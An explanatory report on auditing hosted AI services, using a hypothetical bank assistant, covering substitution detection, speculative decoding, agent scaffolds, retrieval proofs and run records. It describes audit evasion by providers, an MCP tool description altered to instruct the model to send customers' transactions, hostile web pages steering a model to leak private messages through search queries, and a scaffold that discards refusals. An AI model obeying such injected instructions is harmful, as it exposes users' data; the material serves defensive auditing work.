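A dishonest provider can also use its router to send suspected tests to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* models two hypothetical providers. One spots tests by comparing prompts with known benchmark questions. The other substitutes the cheaper model at random, but less often when it suspects an audit.

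Suppose the bank recognizes 90% of an auditor's requests and sends half of all unrecognized requests to the cheaper model. Only 5% of the auditor's requests reach that model, so the auditor measures a failure rate of

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5% = 1.2%

Customers, whose requests never look like tests, experience a failure rate of 3%.

Evaluators can get special treatment even when nobody intends to deceive them. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both have programs that give approved security researchers different access, so results from those accounts may not apply to the public. Evaluators should also test through ordinary paid accounts, with prompts that resemble real customers' questions. Auditing answers that real customers have already received would be better still, as long as the provider had to commit to its evidence before knowing which answers the auditor would pick.

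### Committing to the model's internal features

SVIP asks the provider for a summary of the model's internal state after the model has answered. A dishonest provider can therefore answer the customer with a cheap model, wait for the verifier's question, and compute the summary with the advertised model. The later commit-open protocol in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) requires the provider to make a commitment before the verifier asks.

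1. For each token, a public sparse autoencoder reads the model's internal state at one agreed layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes such a state as a few active features out of many thousands.
2. The provider keeps the 32 strongest features for each token and puts them in a Merkle tree, together with digests of the request and response. It returns the root with the answer.
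3. The verifier picks random tokens, and the provider opens their entries.
4. The verifier compares the features with reference values from a public library of 96 probe prompts. The score is the average difference, measured in units of normal hardware noise, and a high score means rejection.

Liu tested the protocol on three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It detected all 17 simulated attackers, including smaller models trained to imitate the advertised model's features. The most successful of these scored 4.19, above the threshold of 1.51, which was the highest score in 112 honest runs. In a comparison with 11 attackers, the commit-open protocol caught all of them and an SVIP-style test caught none. The commitment added at most 2.1% to computing time when the server processed 32 requests together, and 18.5% for a single request.

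Liu did not test models above 9 billion parameters or attackers who fully retrain a substitute. The commitment also doesn't prove that the committed features produced the answer, so a provider can answer with one model and run the advertised model alongside it to create the evidence. Liu found that this takes 97% as long as honest service, so it saves almost nothing. That should deter a provider that wants to cut costs, but not one that wants to give a particular customer a different answer.

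The scoring rule also suggests that the experiments support the protocol only for known prompts. Liu calculates that anyone who invents 32 features without running the model will score at least 37 against the whole library, because the library refers to 1,472 features and 32 can match only a few of them. The same arithmetic would apply to an honest record of an ordinary conversation, so the honest scores near 1 appear to come from running the probe prompts themselves. If so, a provider could recognize those prompts and use the advertised model only for them.

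### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a second model legitimately contributes to an answer. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the advertised model, called the target, checks them all in one forward pass, which is much faster than generating them one by one. With the right acceptance rule, this doesn't change the target's output distribution.

Let p(x) be the target's probability for token x and q(x) the draft model's. The draft model proposes x with probability q(x), and the service accepts it with some probability a(x). Accepted proposals therefore produce x with probability q(x)·a(x). This must not exceed p(x), because whatever the service does after a rejection can only make x more likely. Since a(x) also can't exceed 1, the highest acceptance probability is

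a(x) = min(1, p(x) / q(x))

With this choice, accepted proposals produce x with probability min(p(x), q(x)), which falls short of p(x) by max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Added up over all tokens, these shortfalls equal the probability of a rejection. After a rejection, the service can therefore fill the gap exactly by drawing a token in proportion to its shortfall:

r(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ_y max(0, p(y) − q(y))

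The total probability of x is then min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x), as if the target had generated it alone.

Suppose BankGPT has written "This mortgage looks" and only two tokens are possible.

| Next token | Target p | Draft q | Accepted with probability | From accepted drafts | After a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "affordable" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
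| "risky" | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The draft model proposes "affordable" too often, so the service rejects a quarter of those proposals and writes "risky" instead. This raises the probability of "risky" by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, to the target model's 0.4.

### Relaxed acceptance

A rejection wastes work because the service also discards every draft token after the rejected one. A provider can save time by accepting more drafts than the exact rule allows. For example, it could multiply the ratio p/q by 1.2 before capping it at 1, so it accepts "affordable" 90% of the time. The table assumes that the draft model proposes four tokens at a time and that each has the same chance of acceptance.

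| Acceptance rule | "affordable" | "risky" | Drafts rejected | Average tokens per target pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 60% | 40% | 20% | 3.4 |
| Ratio multiplied by 1.2 | 72% | 28% | 8% | 4.3 |
| Accept every draft | 80% | 20% | 0% | No target pass needed |

The relaxed rule produces about a quarter more tokens per pass, but BankGPT warns the customer 28% of the time instead of 40%, even though the target model's weights and temperature haven't changed. If the service accepts every draft token, the customer gets the draft model's answer.

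The provider should therefore commit to the acceptance rule. With the exact rule, replacing the draft model affects only speed, so it doesn't require a new audit. With a relaxed rule, the draft model influences the answers, so the evaluator has to test the two models together and the provider has to commit to both.

Song's FlashProve-Next judges only whether the final tokens comply with the committed sampling rule. If they all do, using a draft model is legitimate. A verifier shouldn't judge tokens by which model first proposed them, because the exact rule gives the target's distribution even if the draft model proposed every accepted token. A check on origin would also miss tokens that the target generated at the wrong temperature. Rejected drafts don't count toward the total computation, so a provider can't use them to dilute its bad tokens.

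If the random numbers are committed, as in a service that supports replay, the verifier can check each token separately. The service works out which token the target model would have drawn with those numbers and accepts the draft token only if it matches. In the two-token example, a draft model that uses the same random numbers matches 80% of the time, so the service is no slower than under the exact rule. If the service accepted every draft, the verifier could identify a wrong token in the other 20% of cases. Without the random numbers, the verifier can't infer anything about the acceptance rule from a single "affordable" and needs many samples to detect that warnings have become rarer.

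### Cached answers

A response cache stores finished answers and reuses them for matching requests without running a model, so a cached answer can come from a configuration that the provider has since replaced. If the bank corrects BankGPT's rule on pensions, for example, the cache might keep returning advice based on the old rule. Caches that also reuse answers for similar requests are riskier, because a customer earning $60,000 could receive an answer written for someone earning $80,000.

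The bank can prevent both errors by requiring an exact match of the whole request, including any earlier conversation, and of the current manifest root. It should also label cached answers with their original date.

Prompt caching is less of a concern than caching answers. It stores the model's intermediate results for text that many requests share, such as the system prompt, and the model still generates a new answer. A stored answer about mortgage rates can be wrong the next day even if the bank hasn't changed any part of its configuration.

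## Agent code, retrieved documents and live tool outputs

A mortgage rate comes from outside the model, so it can change overnight. When BankGPT looks up a rate, reads a web page or asks another company for a credit score, the bank can't commit to the reply beforehand because it doesn't exist yet. An agent may take dozens of such steps before it answers, and each reply affects what it does next.

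### Fixed parts and live parts

Much of an agent is ordinary code and settings. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, defines a scaffold (there called a harness) as three procedures: one chooses what the model sees, one carries out the model's actions and updates the agent's state, and one decides when the run ends. The bank can commit to all of this code, even though the content passing through it changes on every run. The commitment should include any extra model calls the scaffold makes, for example to summarize a long conversation.

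| Part of the agent | Can the bank fix it in advance? | What to commit or record |
|---|---|---|
| Loop code, including retry and stopping rules | Yes | Commit the value |
| Tool definitions | Yes, if the agent refuses changed ones | Commit the value |
| Permissions | Yes | Commit the list of allowed actions and which ones need the customer's approval |
| Retrieval settings | Yes | Commit the search method, passage length and number of passages returned |
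| Document collection | Only as it stands at one moment | Commit each version |
| Search results and web pages | No | Commit a rule for permitted sources, record the content |
| Memory from earlier sessions | No | Commit a rule for what the agent may store, record each change |
| Replies from other services | No | Commit a list of permitted services, record the replies |

An agent writes part of its own memory. If BankGPT stores an incorrect rate from a web page, it may repeat the error weeks later, so the record of each change to memory should identify the run that made it.

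### How much the scaffold changes results

Starace ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that the same model's score varied by up to 28 points depending on the scaffold.

The effect isn't always that large. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models on programming tasks, also with three scaffolds. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of six comparisons between scaffolds showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the others. Over the 642 tasks that every run attempted, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

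The scaffold had a bigger effect on cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, and its accuracy did not differ significantly between them. A provider therefore has a financial reason to switch scaffolds after an audit, and an accuracy test might not reveal the switch.

A stable average can also hide changes in individual tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without making it better overall. For example, BankGPT could keep its overall score with a new scaffold but start failing on pensions. The paper also found that agreement between model rankings under different scaffolds ranged from 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard to 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the low figure is very uncertain.

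The evidence on safety is more reassuring. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a large study by Gringras, covering six frontier models and four deployment configurations, which found that scaffolds had only small effects on measured safety when the test format stayed the same. This suggests that an ordinary scaffold update is less likely to cause accidental harm, but it is weak evidence about a scaffold that someone has deliberately altered, for example to discard refusals and ask the model again.

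Measuring the effect of a single change requires a reasonably large test. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one scaffold option moved GPT-4o's score by 0.267 on 15 customer-service tasks. That is a difference of only four tasks, and the noise in single runs was about two tasks.

The provider should commit to the whole container in which the agent works, not just the loop code. With two of the scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the agent and the grader used different copies of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with its copy and the grader then crashed.

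### Tool descriptions that change after approval

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Each tool server sends the agent a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and input format. The scaffold puts this list into the text the model reads, so whoever runs the server can write instructions to the model.

Suppose the bank approves a credit-score tool with the description "Returns a customer's credit score". A month later, the company that runs the tool adds an instruction to include the customer's recent transactions in every request. MCP lets a server change its tool list at any time. If the bank's scaffold loads the latest list, BankGPT will receive the new instruction without the bank's approval, and none of the digests in the bank's manifest will change.

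Changes made in good faith can also affect an agent's performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. The bank should therefore commit to the complete list of tools as well as each tool's description.

The bank hashes each tool's name, description and input format when it approves the tool, and adds the hashes to BankGPT's manifest. The scaffold compares every tool list it receives with the manifest and rejects any tool that doesn't match. If the tool company also signs its definitions and publishes them in a log, the bank can check whether other customers get the same definitions.

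Holding the tool's description constant doesn't prevent the company from changing the program on its server. The bank therefore has to treat the tool's replies as outside data unless the server can attest to its software.

### Signing each tool request

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, propose a signed manifest for MCP, but theirs describes a single tool request rather than the tool. It has three parts:

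M = (M_u, M_m, τ)

M_u contains what the user can see, such as the task. M_m contains the tool's identifier, the permitted actions and the policy that applies, and τ is a timestamp. A request goes through these steps:

1. Software converts the model's output into a manifest and encodes it in a standard form.
2. It checks the manifest against policy rules and rejects the request if any rule fails.
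3. A protected key module signs the manifest's digest.
4. The system verifies the signature before the tool runs.
5. A Merkle-tree log records the accepted request, and auditors receive the log's root, a digest of the tool's output and the timings.

If an attacker changed the permitted action from "read" to "transfer" after the signature, verification would fail. The researchers tested the design with up to 50,000 manifests and three language models. In four test settings, including healthcare and finance, the design rejected 98.7% to 99.4% of invalid requests, and verification took 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds on average. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

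| Part removed | Measure | Full system | Without the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Invalid requests accepted | 0.8% | 18.7% |
| Timestamp checks | Replayed requests detected | 99.1% | 22.8% |
| Log | Completeness of audit records | 99.5% | 42.3% |

The experiment is better evidence that each part is needed than of how reliable a real system would be. Signature and timestamp checks should reject almost every forged or expired request, so even 0.8% suggests a gap in the rules or the software. Verification succeeded only about 80% of the time at every scale, partly because key revocations spread slowly. The large workloads were synthetic, and the paper's table of settings still has placeholders for details such as the signature scheme.

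The design also assumes an honest signer, since Jamshidi and colleagues exclude insider attacks. It can protect the bank from someone who tampers with its requests, but customers still have to trust the bank. The design doesn't detect a changed tool description either, but it could with a small addition. M_m could include the digest of the approved description, and a policy rule could reject requests made under any other description.

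### Committing to a document collection

BankGPT also searches the bank's mortgage policies, using retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts the customer's question the same way and gives the model the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

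The bank can commit to a snapshot of the collection by building a Merkle tree over its passages. The bank can then prove that any passage BankGPT used was in the snapshot, much as it would prove that an entry is in a log. This prevents the bank from inventing a policy after a dispute begins.

Membership doesn't show that the search returned the best passages. In this example, each embedding has only two numbers, and the question's embedding is (3, 4).

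| Passage | Embedding | Squared distance from the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Repayments must stay below 35% of income" | (3, 5) | 0² + 1² = 1 |
| "Our premium mortgage offers flexible terms" | (6, 8) | 3² + 4² = 25 |

An honestly run search returns the repayment rule. If the bank returns the advertisement instead, it can still prove that the advertisement is in the snapshot. But to show that no better passage exists, the bank has to account for every passage it didn't return. For a million passages with 384 numbers each, a direct proof would cover 384 million squared differences for every question.

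### Proving that the search followed the rules

Search engines use shortcuts to avoid comparing the question with every passage. Verifiable vector search proves that the provider followed a published shortcut on a committed snapshot.

*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) groups the embeddings into equally long lists, each with a central point. A search finds the central points closest to the question, scores the entries in those lists using compressed embeddings, and returns the best matches. The provider creates a zero-knowledge proof only if someone challenges a result. With room for 65,536 embeddings and a broad search, creating a proof took 24 seconds and 447 gibibytes of memory on a 256-core server. Verifying it took 11 milliseconds.

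The shortcut often misses the best match. On a standard set of a million embeddings, with the more accurate of two settings, the search ranked the true nearest neighbor first 50% of the time and included it in the top 100 results 96% of the time. A proof is still valid when the search misses the best match, because it only shows that the provider followed the procedure.

*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs for a more accurate kind of search, the usual choice for large collections. The index links each embedding to some of its neighbors, and the search follows these links toward the question's embedding. The proof shows that every link and embedding on the path came from the committed index, and that the search chose the closest candidate at each step. In all the settings below, the search ranked the true nearest neighbor first more than 90% of the time.

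| Collection | Time to prove one search | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million embeddings of 128 numbers | 0.80 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 100 million embeddings of 128 numbers | 1.98 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 1 million embeddings of 960 numbers | 36.7 seconds | 1.94 seconds |

Proving time depends mainly on the length of the path and of the embeddings, so proving takes only 2.5 times as long for a collection 100 times larger. In a complete question-answering system, the most accurate setting needed 13.3 seconds of proving per question. Shortening the embeddings to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds but lowered answer scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points.

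A dishonest provider can hide documents through the way it builds the index. The bank could include an inconvenient policy in the snapshot but give it no incoming links. Searches would never find it, and every proof would still be valid. Avramov and colleagues leave this problem out of scope but note that existing techniques can prove that an index is well formed. An evaluator with confidential access could also rebuild the index, or search for a sample of known passages and count how many are found. Neither system proves that each embedding matches its text, so the evaluator should also recompute a sample of the embeddings.

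### Collections that change every hour

If the bank updates its policies every hour, it needs 24 snapshots a day. With V3DB, the bank must reorganize the lists and publish a new commitment for each update. Building the index took 39 to 207 seconds for a million embeddings of 128 numbers. For a million embeddings of 960 numbers, the more accurate setting took 76 minutes, so the next update would arrive before the bank had finished indexing the previous one.

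Atlas prepares its tables one column at a time. On one GPU, each column takes 9.6 seconds for a million embeddings and 1,411 seconds for 100 million. The main table has 129 columns, 128 for the numbers in each embedding and one for its identifier, so preparing it would take about 21 minutes for a million embeddings and 51 hours for 100 million.

A plain Merkle tree is much faster to update. Changing 1,000 passages out of a million takes about 20,000 new digests, which an ordinary computer can compute in a fraction of a second. The bank could therefore log a new Merkle root every hour but rebuild its large search index only once a day. It would keep the day's new passages in a small second index and prove both searches for each question. It would also need a list of withdrawn passages, or an outdated policy could keep appearing in search results until the next rebuild.

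Each answer should identify the snapshot it used, and customers' software should reject answers based on old snapshots. Qiu and colleagues rely on signed bulletins or a public log to establish which snapshot is current. The bank must also be able to reconstruct old snapshots for disputes, but storing the hourly changes is enough.

Because no evaluator can test every hourly version, the bank can instead commit to a rule for adding documents, such as approval by two named employees. The evaluator can then plant false rates and hidden instructions in a test collection and see how BankGPT responds.

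### Evidence about live replies

For a live reply, such as a competitor's mortgage rate from a comparison website, the bank can offer three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it requires | How the bank could still cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digest logged when the reply arrives | The bank hasn't changed its copy since | Only the bank's software | Make up the reply before logging it |
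| A signature from the source | The source issued this content | A source that signs its replies | Present an old reply as current, unless the signature covers the time and the request |
| A proof of the encrypted web session | The website's server sent this content | An independent notary | Collude with the notary |

The bank could not prove to others what the website sent just by saving their encrypted traffic. Websites use an encryption protocol called TLS, in which the server proves its identity at the start of a connection. After that, both sides authenticate messages with shared secret keys, so the bank could write a fake reply that is indistinguishable from a real one.

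Protocols such as TLSNotary solve this by splitting the bank's side of the connection between the bank and a notary, so that neither has the complete keys at first. The bank must commit to the encrypted reply before reading it, and the notary signs that commitment. The bank can later reveal the line with the mortgage rate and keep the rest private. This is the most useful method for ordinary web pages because the website doesn't have to cooperate, but it is slower than a normal connection and works only if the notary is independent.

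The bank is the source of its own rate catalog, so a source signature would come only from the bank. Publishing each day's rates in a log would be better evidence, because the bank couldn't later claim that the catalog contained a different rate.

The bank could also consult several websites and use only the reply it likes best, and all three kinds of evidence would still be valid for that reply. To prevent this, the committed loop code should fix which sources BankGPT consults and record every request, including those whose replies it ignores.

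### Authentic but false

A comparison website can publish the wrong rate, and a notary's signature on the page doesn't make the rate correct. Song's response proofs also don't cover whether tool outputs are true.

The gap between a record and the facts is wider when an agent acts as well as reads. Suppose BankGPT submits a mortgage application. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, an experimental format for such records, separates four events that a single log entry might merge:

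- Decision: the bank's rules allowed BankGPT to submit the application.
- Control: the software sent the instruction, or the application system received it.
- Execution: the application system reported that it submitted the application.
- Effect: someone observed the application in the underwriters' queue.

An authentic record of one event does not prove that the next event happened. Comparing digests of the authorized and executed actions can reveal that a $300,000 application became one for $350,000. The format treats missing evidence as missing rather than as a pass. An effect record also states whether the observer was the program that acted or an independent one. For BankGPT, a record signed by the underwriters would be stronger evidence than a second record from the application system. But Abak accepts that anyone with a valid key can sign a false report, and the format cannot detect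 it.

### Web search in WhatsApp

Meta's October 2026 white paper on Private Processing shows how a live search can take a request outside the part of a system that attestation covers. If a user asks for something recent, such as a sports score, a model inside the protected machine writes a search query based on the request and the conversation. The machine sends the query unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. The results return to the protected machine, where the model uses them to write its answer.

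Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each user request to five queries, and doesn't attach the user's identity. The app displays the exact queries and the sources, and users can turn web search off.

These measures mostly protect the user's privacy and don't authenticate the results. The attestation covers the model that wrote the query and the software that received the results, but not the servers in between or the search company. Someone who controlled those servers could remove a source or add a false one without invalidating the attestation. The user could look up the listed sources, but couldn't tell which results were missing.

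Meta could improve this by having the protected machine open its own encrypted connection to the search company, with Meta's servers only relaying the traffic. Meta then couldn't read the query or alter the results. The reviewed software could also log a digest of what arrived, though the search company would still decide what to return.

The same boundary affects privacy. According to the white paper's list of threats, instructions hidden in untrusted text can't expose data to outsiders, because features built on the system share nothing with anyone else. Web search is an exception, since queries leave the protected machine. If the model can search again after reading a hostile web page, the attacker could try to make it put private messages into the remaining four queries, which have room for 400 characters. Meta cites the risk of such attacks as one reason it limits the number of queries.

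### Reconstructing a run afterward

Even if the bank can't commit to live data in advance, it can preserve exactly what its agent saw. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that records a whole agent run in one file, called a capsule. The capsule contains the model calls, tool calls and other interactions between the agent and outside systems. The software signs the capsule, adds a trusted timestamp and enters it in a Merkle-tree log. It can also remove passwords and other secrets and include a signed statement that it did so.

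If the customer with the unsuitable mortgage complained six months later, an auditor could use a complete capsule to see which policies BankGPT retrieved, what rate the catalog returned, what the model wrote at each step and which tools it then called. If the bank had edited the stored rate, the signature check would fail. In tests, NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried.

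The capsule also preserves the outside data, which is D in the formula y = F(W, C, x, r, D). If the bank committed to the weights and configuration and kept the random seed, the auditor can use the recorded replies to replay the answer.

NovaFabric doesn't yet do all of this. One of its four replay modes substitutes stored model responses for live ones. No live model calls occurred in any of ten test scenarios. However, only two of ten workloads with tools ran to completion, because the software can't yet substitute stored tool replies. NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and MCP tool call, but only about 65% of all the evidence the scenarios were supposed to produce. An auditor should check which kinds of events a capsule covers before concluding that something didn't happen. Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false capsule, so the bank should send digests to an outside log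 during the run, before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

A perfect record of one run doesn't predict the next, because the outside data will be different. If an agent makes 20 tool calls and each has a 95% chance of returning the same reply as last time, all 20 replies will match only 36% of the time. A single different reply can change every later step. Consistent decisions aren't necessarily correct either. Seyedkazemi Ardebili cites a study of thousands of runs by financial agents that found no detectable correlation between consistency and accuracy.

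Permissions support firmer predictions. If the committed code can't submit an application until the customer presses a confirmation button, that limit holds whatever a web page or tool reply contains. An evaluator can verify it by reviewing the code, without anticipating every possible reply. No such rule can guarantee good mortgage advice, so the evaluator can only test BankGPT's advice on a wide range of tool replies, including hostile ones, and report how often it fails.
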